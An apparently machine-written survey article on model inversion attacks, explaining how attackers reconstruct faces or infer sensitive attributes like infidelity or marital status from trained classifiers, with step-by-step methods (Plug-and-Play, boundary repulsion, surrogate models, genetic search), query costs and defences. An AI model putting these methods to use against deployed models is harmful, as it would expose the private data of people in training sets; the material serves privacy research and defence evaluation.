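# What determines how well model inversion works: access, architecture, memorisation and the link between inputs and outputs

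## What does model inversion recover, and how is success measured?

Model inversion means using a trained machine-learning model to infer or reconstruct its training data, or data later fed to it. The usual example is a face recognition network. Its developers train it on photographs of a few hundred people to name the person in a picture, then release it as a file of numbers, without the photographs. Someone who has the file can still produce a recognisable face for one of those people, and sometimes so can someone who can only send the network pictures and read its answers. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the same kind of attack on medical images, private text and the links of social networks.

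Model inversion attacks succeed against some models and fail against others. Researchers have offered several explanations: how much of the model the attacker can see, how strongly its outputs depend on its inputs, how much it memorises, and what architecture it has. Testing these explanations requires a way to tell whether an attack worked, which is hard because a bad reconstruction can mean either that the model does not contain the information or that this particular attack missed it.

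### Four different goals

Attackers want different things, so "success" has no single meaning. *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on image models by Wen, Liu and colleagues, found no consensus on a definition or metrics.

The most modest goal is to recover one missing fact about a person. The attacker already has most of the person's record and uses the model to infer the sensitive entry, as in the 2014 attack that inferred patients' genetic markers from a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Each guess is right or wrong, and its accuracy should be compared with that of guessing from the rest of the record without the model.

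Class reconstruction tries to produce an image of what the members of one class look like. If each class is one person, the image shows that person's face. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) compares the attacker to a sketch artist who draws from what the model has learned instead of from a witness's description. A sketch can identify someone without matching any photograph of them, and most published attacks on image classifiers aim only for this kind of likeness.

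Recovering individual training examples is harder. Wen and colleagues cite critics who say that one representative face per class falls well short of this. In most known successes, the attacker has extra information, either gradients that a participant shares during joint training (which Zhou and colleagues class separately, as gradient inversion) or versions of the model from before and after an update. One method needs only the finished model's parameters, but its proof covers a restricted family of networks that sort inputs into two classes.

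The last goal is to recover the input that produced an output the attacker has observed, such as the photograph behind a particular list of probabilities. A common method is to run many public images through the target model (the model under attack) and store each image with its output. The attacker then trains a second network on these pairs to map outputs back to images. Given a new output, this network produces a guess at the image in a single pass, even if the image was never in the training set.

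A factor that helps with one goal may not help with another. Suppose a network has stored one odd photograph of a woman in detail, including the lamp behind her. This helps an attacker who wants to recover the photograph but does little for one who wants to know what her face looks like in general. When an attacker is rebuilding a picture that the network never trained on, success depends on how much of the input survives in the output, not on memorisation. Struppek and colleagues point out that class reconstruction is also limited by what the classifier learns. To tell one person from the rest, it needs only some combination of features that nobody else has, and it may never learn the person's other features.

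Membership inference is a related but different attack, in which the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set.

### From a bare label to the whole model

A classifier with $C$ classes first computes a raw score for each, the logits $o_1, \dots, o_C$. The softmax function then turns these into probabilities:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{o_j}}$$

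The list of all $C$ probabilities is the confidence vector, and the class with the largest probability is the predicted label. Each step from logits to label discards information. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, but so do logits of 15, 12 and 11, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The label shows only that the first class had the largest probability.

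With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class for each input. Less restricted black-box access returns the confidence vector, which lets the attacker compute the loss for any class. Some services return a hidden representation, an internal list of numbers that summarises the input. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and parameters, sees the logits and every layer, and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes.

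Struppek and colleagues consider white-box access a realistic assumption, since models can leak and a dishonest cloud provider already has them. Access can also be mixed, as when an encoder can only be queried but the layers after it are public. Wen and colleagues place such cases between pure black-box and full white-box access. White-box access includes all the weaker kinds, because someone with the parameters can ignore them and read only the labels.

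### The generator-based attack

The obvious way to reconstruct a face is to start from noise and adjust the pixels until the target model gives the person a high probability. This worked to some extent on small early networks, but Struppek and colleagues report that it fails completely on deep ones. The search ends in images that score highly but show nothing recognisable, because only a tiny fraction of possible pixel patterns are faces.

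Since 2020 most attacks have therefore searched only among realistic images. The attacker first trains a generator $G$ on public data, such as web photographs of people unconnected with the target model. The usual kind is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image, and a discriminator learns to tell such images from real ones. After that the attacker normally leaves the generator alone and adjusts the code. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, write the problem as

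$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}\big(T(G(z)), c\big) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(z; G)$$

where $T$ is the target model and $c$ the class the attacker is after. The identity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}$ is small when the target model gives class $c$ a high probability for the generated image; the simplest version is minus the logarithm of that probability. The second term penalises unrealistic images, often by way of the discriminator, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

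A white-box attacker computes the gradient of this expression with respect to $z$ by working back through the target model and then the generator. The attacker then moves $z$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Other attackers have to find the direction another way. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 19 attacks and defences, includes black-box attacks that search with genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning. Its label-only attacks either estimate a direction from where the predicted label flips, or train a surrogate model and attack that with full access.

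### The Plug-and-Play attack, step by step

A large share of the published measurements come from one attack of this family, Plug-and-Play, which Struppek and colleagues introduced. The name refers to using one ready-made generator against many target models. For faces, the generator is StyleGAN2, pre-trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. The target models are trained on FaceScrub (530 actors and actresses) or on the 1,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA, another celebrity dataset.

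The attacker draws 2,000 random codes, or 5,000 for CelebA, and turns each into an image. The target model scores every image and its mirror image for every class. For each class, the attacker keeps the 200 codes with the highest average score.

The attacker then optimises the intermediate code, a vector of 512 numbers that StyleGAN2 computes from a random code, over 50 steps (70 for CelebA). At each step, the attacker crops the generated image to the face, shrinks it to the size the target model expects, takes a slightly smaller random crop and uses the gradient to update the code. The random crop makes the search less likely to settle on an image that scores well in only one exact alignment.

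The loss is an unusual one. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit of the wanted class is $y_c - 1$, which shrinks to nothing as the probability nears 1, and a code that starts badly tends to stay roughly as it started. Struppek and colleagues use a distance from hyperbolic geometry instead. It compares the normalised logits $u = o/\|o\|_1$ with a vector $v$ that has 0.9999 in the place of the wanted class and 0 elsewhere:

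$$\cosh d = 1 + \frac{2\,|u-v|^2}{a\,b}, \qquad a = 1-|u|^2, \quad b = 1-|v|^2$$

Here $|\cdot|$ is the ordinary length of a vector, and the distance $d$ is the loss, whose gradient stays usable at high scores. Plug-and-Play has no realism term, because a discriminator would keep the images close to the generator's training photographs and away from the target's.

By now nearly all 200 images score close to 1 on the target model, whether the likeness is good or bad. To choose among them, the attacker cuts 100 random patches from each image, averages the target model's score over the patches, and keeps the 50 images with the highest average. The attacker expects a real likeness to lose less of its score when cropped than an image that scored high by accident.

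Struppek and colleagues attacked a ResNeSt-101 network trained on FaceScrub, changing one component of the attack at a time. The full attack reached 93.95% accuracy, meaning that a separate classifier assigned that share of the images to the right person. Accuracy fell to 76.02% with cross-entropy and to 79.43% with an added discriminator loss. Dropping the first selection lowered it by less than four points. The final selection keeps only the best quarter of the attempts, so the 93.95% applies to those, and accuracy without this selection was 80.46%. Replacing StyleGAN2 with BigGAN, a generator they had spent little time tuning, lowered accuracy to 57.66% on the same target model.

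The method has hardly changed since. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) uses StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, 50 steps and 100 target people, none of whom appear in the generator's training data. Zhang and colleagues also use the attack, and observe that the target model's outputs guide every stage, as probabilities in the two selections and as normalised logits between them.

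### Ways of scoring a reconstruction

The target model's own score is not a useful measure of success because the attack directly raises it. Zhang and colleagues followed attacks on defended models step by step and found that the model's probability for the intended class was near its maximum while the image was still a poor match for the person. Researchers therefore train a second classifier, the evaluator, on the same private photographs. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluator assigns to the intended class. The looser top-5 accuracy is the share for which the intended class is among the evaluator's five most probable.

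Feature distance compares images using the second-to-last layer of a recognition network, which represents each image as a vector and places pictures of the same person close together. Researchers measure the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest private photograph of the intended person, then average these distances. For the full attack described above, Struppek and colleagues report 0.72, using features from FaceNet, a face recognition network trained on other data. They compare this with 0.63, the average distance between real FaceScrub photographs of one person. This comparison makes the attack look somewhat better than it is, because 0.72 uses only the distance to the nearest photograph, while 0.63 is an average over all pairs. Distances also depend on the network that supplies the features, so values from different networks are not comparable.

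Many papers also report the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of the reconstructions with those of the private images; lower is better. A more accurate attack can have a worse distance. In Qiu and colleagues' low-resolution tests, the PLG-MI attack had an accuracy of 99.8% and a distance of 74, while the Plug-and-Play attack had 84.4% and 31.

Pixel measures, such as the mean squared difference between two images, suit attempts to recover a specific image, either a particular training photograph or the input that produced a particular output. They mean very little for class reconstruction, because a perfect likeness in a new pose would score badly against every photograph in the training set.

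### High scores for the wrong face

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested the standard attack accuracy metric. They showed Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that takes images and text, each reconstruction from 27 setups with four real photographs of the intended person, and asked whether the pictures showed the same individual. On ordinary FaceScrub photographs, Gemini had answered yes for 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of non-matching ones.

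The table below shows some of the results. IF-GMI is a successor to Plug-and-Play that also adjusts the generator's inner layers. MetFaces is a set of 1,336 portraits from works of art. The last two columns give the share of images that the standard evaluator assigned to the intended person, first for the images that Gemini matched and then for the images it did not.

| Attack and target model | Private data / public data | Standard attack accuracy | Gemini match rate | Evaluator agrees, matches | Evaluator agrees, non-matches |
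|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-Play, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub / FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| Plug-and-Play, MaxViT | FaceScrub / FFHQ | 79.5% | 30.2% | 84.8% | 77.2% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub / FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub / MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA / other people in CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
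| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA / FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% | 88.9% | 88.5% |

In most rows, the last two columns are within a few points of each other, so the evaluator's answer carried almost no information about likeness as Gemini judged it. Across all the undefended models, the evaluator's false-positive rate ranged from 41% to 99%.

Ho and colleagues trace this to adversarial features. An adversarial example is usually an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier's answer changes. The reverse also exists, where an image looks quite different to people but the classifier's answer stays the same. False positives in model inversion are of this second kind, and they arise in the same way, by optimising an image against a fixed network. Such images often carry over between networks that have learned the same task from the same data, and researchers train the evaluator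 on the same task and data as the target model.

As a check, Ho and colleagues compared the Plug-and-Play reconstructions that had failed as likenesses with ordinary FFHQ photographs, each paired at random with a FaceScrub name. The evaluator assigned the intended name to 89.04% of the failed reconstructions and 0.94% of the photographs. If the evaluator accepted faces too easily, it would have accepted the photographs too, so the agreement between the two networks must come from the optimisation. The test is weaker evidence about what the networks agree on. A random stranger under a random name is easy to reject, and some failed reconstructions may share a real trait with the person, such as a hairline or glasses, which both classifiers use but which is not enough for a match.

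The size of the inflation depends on whether Gemini or people judge the images. Four people labelled 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini labelled as matches 22.88% of the images that people had rejected, so its match rates are probably too high if anything. But measured against the human labels, the standard evaluator's false-positive rate was 43.70%, about half the rate in the first row of the table. The human labels covered a mixture of attacks and left out doubtful images, which may explain part of the gap.

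The choice of measure also changes rankings. Under the Plug-and-Play attack, MaxViT looks about twelve points safer than ResNet-18 by the standard measure, but slightly more exposed by Gemini's answers. For a ResNet-101 network, a defence based on transfer learning cut the standard attack accuracy to 34.17%, compared with 43.47% for one that removes some skip connections (links that let signals bypass layers). Gemini's match rates reverse that order, at 25.09% and 19.46% respectively. The standard evaluator is still used, including in the 2026 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, though some researchers now prefer an evaluator trained to withstand adversarial changes.

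### What the attacker's public data contribute

A generator adds details learned from its own training data. FaceScrub pictures are mostly tight crops of faces, yet Plug-and-Play produces whole heads with hair, clothing and a background. Those details come from FFHQ, the generator's training set, so a sharp picture doesn't prove that the target model contained all the information shown.

Attacks tend to work better when the public images are closer to the private ones. When Struppek and colleagues replaced FFHQ with MetFaces, the attack accuracy of Plug-and-Play against ResNeSt-101 fell from 93.95% to 75.04% for FaceScrub and from 82.96% to 37.14% for CelebA. Ho and colleagues found that the same swap reduced IF-GMI's match rate from 34.5% to 1.6%. The target model still held the same information about the same people, but anyone who saw only the 1.6% would have concluded that it leaks almost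 nothing.

Comparisons between levels of access are also confounded, because the attacks usually differ in their generators too. Qiu and colleagues gave every attack the same public data (FFHQ), the same private data (FaceScrub) and, at each resolution, the same target model, but each attack kept its own type of generator. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, the label-only attack LOKT reached 83.4% and the white-box attack Plug-and-Play 84.4%. At 224 by 224, LOKT reached 32.8% and Plug-and-Play 91.3%. LOKT uses a simpler generator than Plug-and-Play's StyleGAN2, so neither gap measures the effect of access alone.

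Mirror, an attack with white-box and black-box versions, gives an odder result. At the higher resolution, the black-box version, which searches with a genetic algorithm, scored 61.1%, while the white-box version scored 34.8%. Knowing the parameters can't itself put an attacker at a disadvantage, because a white-box attacker can also run the black-box search. The gap must therefore come from the search or the scoring. There are signs that it comes from the scoring, since the average FaceNet distance to the nearest private photograph was 1.049 for both versions. The black-box images also looked abnormal, and Qiu and colleagues think this is most likely because the genetic algorithm pushed the codes outside the range the generator handles well. An experiment to isolate the value of access has to use the same generator, public data and evaluator throughout, and give each attacker a search that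 makes good use of the access it has.

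## How much more does a detailed output reveal than a bare label?

A service that answers queries can return anything from a single class label to a full list of probabilities. Hiding the probabilities looks like an easy way to protect the training data, and early experiments supported this idea.

### Counts, confidence values and the line-up test

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks on decision trees that users of BigML, a machine-learning service, had trained on survey data and published. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and each path through it ends in a prediction. One of these trees predicted how happy people were in their marriages. Its training data also recorded whether each person had watched X-rated films in the past year, which the attacker wanted to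 infer. The attacker knew the person's other answers, including the one about marital happiness.

The older method, from the 2014 work on warfarin, needs only query access. The attacker completes the record with each possible answer $v$ in turn, queries the model and picks

$$\hat v = \arg\max_v \; p(v)\,\Pr[\,f(v, x_{\text{known}}) \mid y\,]$$

Here $p(v)$ is the share of respondents who gave answer $v$, and $y$ is the person's true label. The second factor is the probability that the model makes this prediction for people with that label. The attacker reads this probability from a published table of the model's errors. On the marriage survey, about 60% of the people this method flagged as viewers had answered no.

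For some trees BigML also published the number of training respondents who had followed each path. Dividing these counts by the total gives a measure of confidence, and the attacker can use them to weigh the paths that fit the known answers. With the counts, the false positives disappeared. But in a survey of 16,127 people, the attacker found only 0.7% of those who had answered yes, or roughly 20 people, compared with 1.0% without the counts. In a smaller survey about how people like their steak, which included a question on infidelity, the attacker found 21.1% of the yes answers either way, and the counts raised precision, the share of flags that were correct, from 85.7% to 100%. Precision was much lower for people outside the training set, so the counts did expose the respondents. The attacker with the counts also saw the structure of the tree, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate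 the effect of the counts.

Confidence values matter more for faces, because a single label doesn't show how to improve an image. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three small classifiers on photographs of 40 people. They started from a blank image and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the model's confidence that it showed a chosen person. They used the model's parameters to calculate which changes would do this, though for the simplest model they could also estimate them from confidence values alone.

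To test the results, they showed each reconstruction to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, alongside five photographs. The workers had to pick the matching person or say that the person was not shown, so a random guess would be right about one time in six. For the simplest model, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, workers picked the right person more than 80% of the time on average, and skilled workers did so close to 95% of the time. Skilled workers were those who had completed at least five of these tasks and answered at least 75% correctly, so some of the difference comes from selecting people who had done well.

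Fredrikson and colleagues then rounded the confidence values that the softmax model returned. With rounding to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and with rounding to the nearest 0.1, it produced no image. This is probably because a slight change to one pixel moves the confidence by far less than 0.05, so the rounded value stays the same and the attacker can't tell whether the change raised or lowered the confidence. They had not tried to adapt the attack to rounding, and they presented the defence as preliminary.

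### Why many labels reveal more than one

Bare labels are less safe than their coarseness suggests, because an attacker can choose inputs whose labels together give a precise measurement. A single label is coarser than any rounded probability, and carries at most about 10 bits of information if the model has 1,000 classes.

Suppose a model labels one face "Alice" and gives another face a different label. The attacker queries an equal blend of the two faces, then keeps the half of the path between them on which the label changes. Repeating this 20 times locates the change to within a millionth of the distance between the faces. At that point, the model's hidden confidence values for Alice and some other class are equal. With enough such points, the attacker can trace the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs labelled "Alice" from all others.

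In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use the target model's error rate to estimate how far a set of records lies from the decision boundary, then turn that distance into substitute confidence vectors. They train an inversion network on these substitutes, as an attacker with real confidence vectors would.

### Searching for the middle of a class

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, assume that a face deep inside a class's region is more typical of the person than one near the boundary, so they search for the point farthest from the boundary.

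The attacker first draws random faces from a generator until the target model gives one of them the wanted label. This first face is usually a poor likeness. The attacker then picks 32 random points on a small sphere around its latent code $z$, generates a face from each and asks for the labels. Wrong labels show on which side the boundary is close, and the attacker moves the code away from them:

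$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{wrong}} u_n$$

Here $u_n$ is the direction from $z$ to the $n$th point, $N$ is the number of points and $\alpha$ sets the step size. When all 32 faces get the right label, the attacker makes the sphere 30% larger and starts again. The search ends when no larger sphere fits, and the result is the centre of the largest one that did.

Kahla and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the average step approaches the direction of a true gradient as the sphere grows. This is the gradient of the difference between the target class's score and the highest score of any other class, which the attacker never sees. With a curved boundary, the alignment improves only up to a certain radius and then gets worse.

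They tested the method on FaceNet64, a face recognition network for small images, trained on 1,000 people from CelebA. The generator was trained on other people from the same dataset. As the radius grew from 2 to 7.43, attack accuracy rose from 23.00% to 71.67%. The attack reached that radius for all 300 people targeted, so the rise isn't due to difficult targets being dropped. The final accuracy was 75.67%.

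GMI, an early white-box attack, reached only 32.00% with the same generator design, target model and people. As with the Mirror attack, having less access can't be an advantage, so the difference must come from the search. GMI looks for a single code with a high score, and Kahla and colleagues suggest that it gets stuck on narrow peaks that don't represent the person. Their search requires that a whole neighbourhood of faces get the right label.

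### Turning labels into a surrogate model

Boundary repulsion queries the target model separately for each person. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) instead uses queries to train a surrogate model, which the attacker can then attack with full access. This is the LOKT attack from the benchmark of Qiu and colleagues.

The simplest way to train a surrogate is to have the target model label public photographs. This works badly because some of the private people resemble hardly anyone in those photographs, which leaves the surrogate with few examples of them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore train a generator and a classifier together. The generator produces a face for a requested person, the target model labels it, and the classifier learns that label. The classifier also supplies the gradients that train the generator to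 produce faces closer to the request, since the target model returns only labels and can't supply them.

In a test on FaceNet64 and CelebA, a white-box attack reached 5.87% accuracy when run on a surrogate trained on labelled public photographs, and 42.07% when run on a surrogate of the same architecture trained jointly with a generator. In the strongest version of the method, the attacker generates 500 faces for each class, has the target model label them, trains three larger networks on the labelled faces, and attacks all three together.

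A surrogate trained only on labels can still learn which faces the target model gives a high probability. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn, with broad patterns first and exceptions later. The surrogate soon gives a high probability to a generated face that clearly fits a person's pattern, and the target model tends to do the same. When they checked generated faces that the surrogate scored above 0.9, most also had a high probability under the target model, and few had a low one.

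The table below compares attack accuracy for the two label-only methods on CelebA identities, using the same generator architecture for both.

| Target model | Public data | Boundary repulsion | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet64 | Other people in CelebA | 73.93% | 93.20% |
| IR152 | Other people in CelebA | 71.47% | 94.53% |
| VGG16 | Other people in CelebA | 57.40% | 82.80% |
| FaceNet64 | FFHQ | 43.00% | 72.33% |

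The surrogate attack gains about 19 to 29 points. Some of that gain may come from its generator, which has the same design as the other method's but was the only one trained using the target model's labels. Both methods lose more than 20 points when FFHQ replaces the CelebA photographs.

These accuracies come from a standard evaluator, which often accepts poor likenesses. Nguyen and colleagues also showed participants five real photographs of a person alongside one reconstruction from each method. Participants preferred the surrogate attack's image 64.30% of the time. This supports the ranking but doesn't show how many of the images were good likenesses.

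Attacking without confidence values mainly means making more queries. Against FaceNet64, the surrogate attack needed 12.66 million queries and boundary repulsion needed 17.98 million, in runs where the surrogate attack used its own generator design. That is about 42,000 and 60,000 queries, respectively, for each of the 300 people attacked. The surrogates cover all 1,000 people, so attacking the other 700 needs no further queries to the target model.

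Kahla and colleagues give a much lower figure for boundary repulsion of 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. The stopping rule may explain much of the difference, since the search can run 1,000 more rounds of 32 queries on a sphere that never fits. By either count, limiting or charging for queries makes label-only attacks on faces considerably harder.

### When labels do as well as confidence values

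A few labels may be enough when the attacker lacks only one fact about a person, whereas reconstructing a face means recovering thousands of pixel values. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) compared an attacker who sees confidence values with one who sees only labels, using the same target models and records.

Both attackers know the rest of the person's record, including the true value of whatever the model predicts. They query the model once with each possible value of the missing fact. If only one value leads to a correct prediction, the attacker who sees confidence values accepts it as probably the true one. If several values do, this attacker chooses the one with the highest confidence. If none does, this attacker chooses the value for which the model is least confident in its wrong answer.

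The label-only attacker can't break ties this way. Instead, the attacker collects the records for which exactly one value led to a correct prediction, and trains a second model on them to predict the missing fact from the rest of the record. The attacker then uses this second model for everyone.

One of the target models was a decision tree trained on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attackers tried to infer one missing fact, whether the person was married or single. For high earners, the attacker who saw confidence values was right 86.68% of the time, and the attacker who saw only the label was right 86.57% of the time. For low earners, the figures were 64.82% and 64.69%.

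Mehnaz and colleagues' counts of right and wrong guesses show why these results are so close. In this dataset, 86.23% of the high earners were married and 64.73% of the low earners were single. Both attackers guessed "married" for almost every high earner and "single" for almost every low earner, so they scored about as well as that rule would on its own. The labels were enough to learn the rule, and the confidence values revealed very little about the people who didn't fit it. Both attacks also worked equally well on people outside the training set, as one would expect of a general rule about income and marriage.

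The tie is therefore weak evidence that labels generally reveal as much as confidence values. In the steak survey, the attackers had to infer which of four age groups each of 331 people belonged to. The attacker with confidence values was right for 47.13% of them, and the label-only attacker for 40.18%. Always guessing the largest group would have been right for 28.1%.

For 75 of these people, exactly one age group led to a correct prediction, and it was the true group for 72 of them. The confidence values made a difference among the other 256. The attacker who had them identified the right age group for 84 of those people (33%), while the label-only attacker did so for 61 (24%). Random guessing among four groups gives 25%, so the labels were of no use for these 256 people.

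The gap between a detailed output and a bare label closes when changing the missing fact also changes the label, or when a simple rule links the fact to something the attacker already knows. Background knowledge can also make up for some of the detail that a bare label leaves out. In these experiments, the label-only attacker needs the training records' true labels as well as their other fields to assemble the clear cases.

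### Rounding and shortened lists

Label-only attacks still work when probabilities are rounded, provided that rounding doesn't hide which class came first, because the attacker can ignore the probabilities and use only the predicted class. Rounding stopped the 2015 attack because that attack measured slopes by making tiny changes to the input, and rounding hid the small changes in probability that resulted. Boundary repulsion compares whole faces and needs only their labels, so the success of rounding in 2015 is weak evidence of how much the model's answers reveal.

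The same argument applies to a top-k list, which gives only the $k$ most probable classes. Its first entry is the label. If the list includes probabilities, it may hide very little from an attacker targeting one class. Once the attacker has an image that the model assigns to the target person, that person is first on the list, and the attacker can read the probability and try to raise it. A list of names without probabilities still reveals more than a label, since a swap between second and third place shows that the image has crossed another boundary.

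### Keeping the answer constant around each query

A defender can also change how the label responds to the input. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, propose that the released label should stay the same for every input close to the one queried. To achieve this, the service makes $N$ copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. If one label wins clearly enough, a known theorem guarantees that it also wins for every input within the distance

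$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The winning label appears on a noisy copy with a probability of at least $p_A$, and any other label with a probability of at most $p_B$. Because the service estimates these bounds from a finite number of copies, the guarantee can fail with a small probability that the service chooses in advance. When it holds, someone who sees only the label can't tell which of the inputs within that distance produced it.

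This guarantee fits cases where an attacker wants to learn a fact about someone else's query. Jin and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 health insurance records to label people as high-risk or not. Their attacker sees the label "high-risk", knows everything about the person except age, and searches for the ages that would have produced that label. Without the defence, the median range of possible ages was 23.50 years. With 5,000 noisy copies per query, moderate noise widened the range to 27.73 years and lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 92.86%. Stronger noise widened the range to 29.96 years and lowered accuracy to 84.21%.

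For faces, they ran boundary repulsion against FaceNet64 with 100 CelebA identities as targets. Each answer from the defended model used 100 noisy copies.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

At a noise level of 0.10, attack accuracy fell to 4%. The model accuracies were measured on 1,000 photographs, one per person, all of which the undefended model labels correctly, so they may understate the loss of accuracy on harder photographs.

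The defence's other drawback is that the service must run the network 100 times for every answer. Using 10 copies instead of 100 at a noise level of 0.08 lowered the model's accuracy to 78.3% and raised the attack's accuracy to 12%. The defence still did far better than replacing some labels at random, which left attack accuracy at 71% when the model's own accuracy was 95.4%. Random errors probably do little to hinder an attacker who averages over 32 answers at every step.

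Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the flat area around each query, where nearby probes all return the same label and so don't show the attacker which way to move. The distances make this doubtful. With noise of 0.05 and 99% of the copies in agreement, the formula guarantees a constant label only within a distance of about 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a change of about 0.001 to every value in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. The probes in boundary repulsion are separately generated faces, which almost certainly differ by much more, and the attacker enlarges the sphere whenever all the labels agree. More likely, the noise moves the boundaries themselves, so the search settles on a different face.

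The guarantee does not cover this attack. It limits what a label reveals about an unknown input, but an attacker who reconstructs a class chooses the inputs and so already knows them. The evidence that attack accuracy is low therefore comes only from experiments with one attack at its recommended settings, and an attacker who knows about the noise might find settings that work better.

A surrogate attack may also get around the defence. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could copy a defended image classifier by training a second model on its labels. Both the copy and the defended model became less accurate as the noise increased, and they conclude that the method isn't designed to prevent copying. They did not try to invert the copy. Nguyen and colleagues' attack begins by making such a copy, so the 4% for boundary repulsion gives little reason to expect equally good protection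 against it.

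## What do parameters and gradients add to query access?

A copy of a classifier gives the same outputs as the one an attacker can query online, but its parameters also let the attacker calculate how to change an image instead of finding out by trial and error. Attacks that use only queries now recover many of the same faces as white-box attacks, which use the parameters, but white-box attacks still perform better in the best-matched comparisons.

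### The price of a gradient

In a generator-based attack, the white-box attacker needs only one backward pass through the target model and the generator at each step to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every number in the latent code. This takes a few times as much computation as scoring one image.

A black-box attacker who sees confidence values can estimate these derivatives one at a time:

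$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(z + h e_i) - \mathcal{L}(z)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small increment and $e_i$ changes only the $i$th number of the code $z$. The attacker needs one query for the unchanged code and one for each number in it. For StyleGAN2's code of 512 numbers, that is 513 queries per step, or 25,650 for 50 steps. An attacker without a generator would have to vary the pixels instead. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so each step would take 150,529 queries.

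Commercial face recognition services charge $0.001 or more per query, as Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *From Head to Tail* (2025). At $0.001 per query, the 50 steps cost about $26 and the single step in pixels costs about $151. Most of this saving comes from the generator, which a black-box attacker can also have.

However, the $26 pays for optimising only one code, and the Plug-and-Play attack optimises 200 per person. Estimating all the gradients for one person would take about 5.1 million queries and cost more than $5,000. The estimates also require precise confidence values. Most black-box attackers therefore look for a cheaper alternative to estimating the full gradient.

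### Searching with scores alone

*MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same generator for both versions of its attack. The black-box version uses a genetic algorithm that needs only the target model's confidence that an image shows the wanted person.

The attacker generates many random faces and keeps the codes that score highest. To make a new code, the attacker picks two of these as parents, favouring high scorers, and takes each number from one parent or the other. Small random changes to some numbers add variety. The best code of each generation survives unchanged, and the search stops when its score is high enough. Both versions also keep every number, measured at a layer inside the generator, within one standard deviation of its usual value, because codes outside the normal range tend to produce distorted faces.

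An and colleagues tested both versions on six face recognition networks. They used a second network, trained on the same people, to measure how far each reconstruction was from the average of the person's real photographs. The white-box reconstructions were closer for all six networks, by 2% to 20%. The largest difference was for VGG16, where the distance was 55.41 for the white-box version and 69.05 for the other.

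Much of that difference may come from two refinements to the white-box attack. The attacker switches off random neurons in the target model at each step, so that the search can't rely on a few strong features, and then chooses from the largest group of images whose five most probable classes overlap. In a separate test on 50 people, removing both refinements raised the white-box distance from 55.90 to 65.08, close to the black-box result.

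The genetic search also worked on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, to which An and colleagues had uploaded photographs of eight people. Both services identified every reconstruction as the intended person. A separate classifier did so for only three of the eight people (37.5%), so the services' own results overstate the likeness.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, train an agent to search the latent space. The agent receives a random code $s$ and proposes another code $a$, and the attacker moves to

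$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)a$$

The agent's reward is higher when the target model is more confident that the images made from $s'$ and $a$ show the wanted person, and when that person's lead over the next most probable person is larger. Over 40,000 attempts, the agent learns which proposals earn high rewards. Li and colleagues count 80,000 queries per person, two for each attempt. But Han and colleagues' main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0, which makes the two images identical, so one query per attempt would have been enough.

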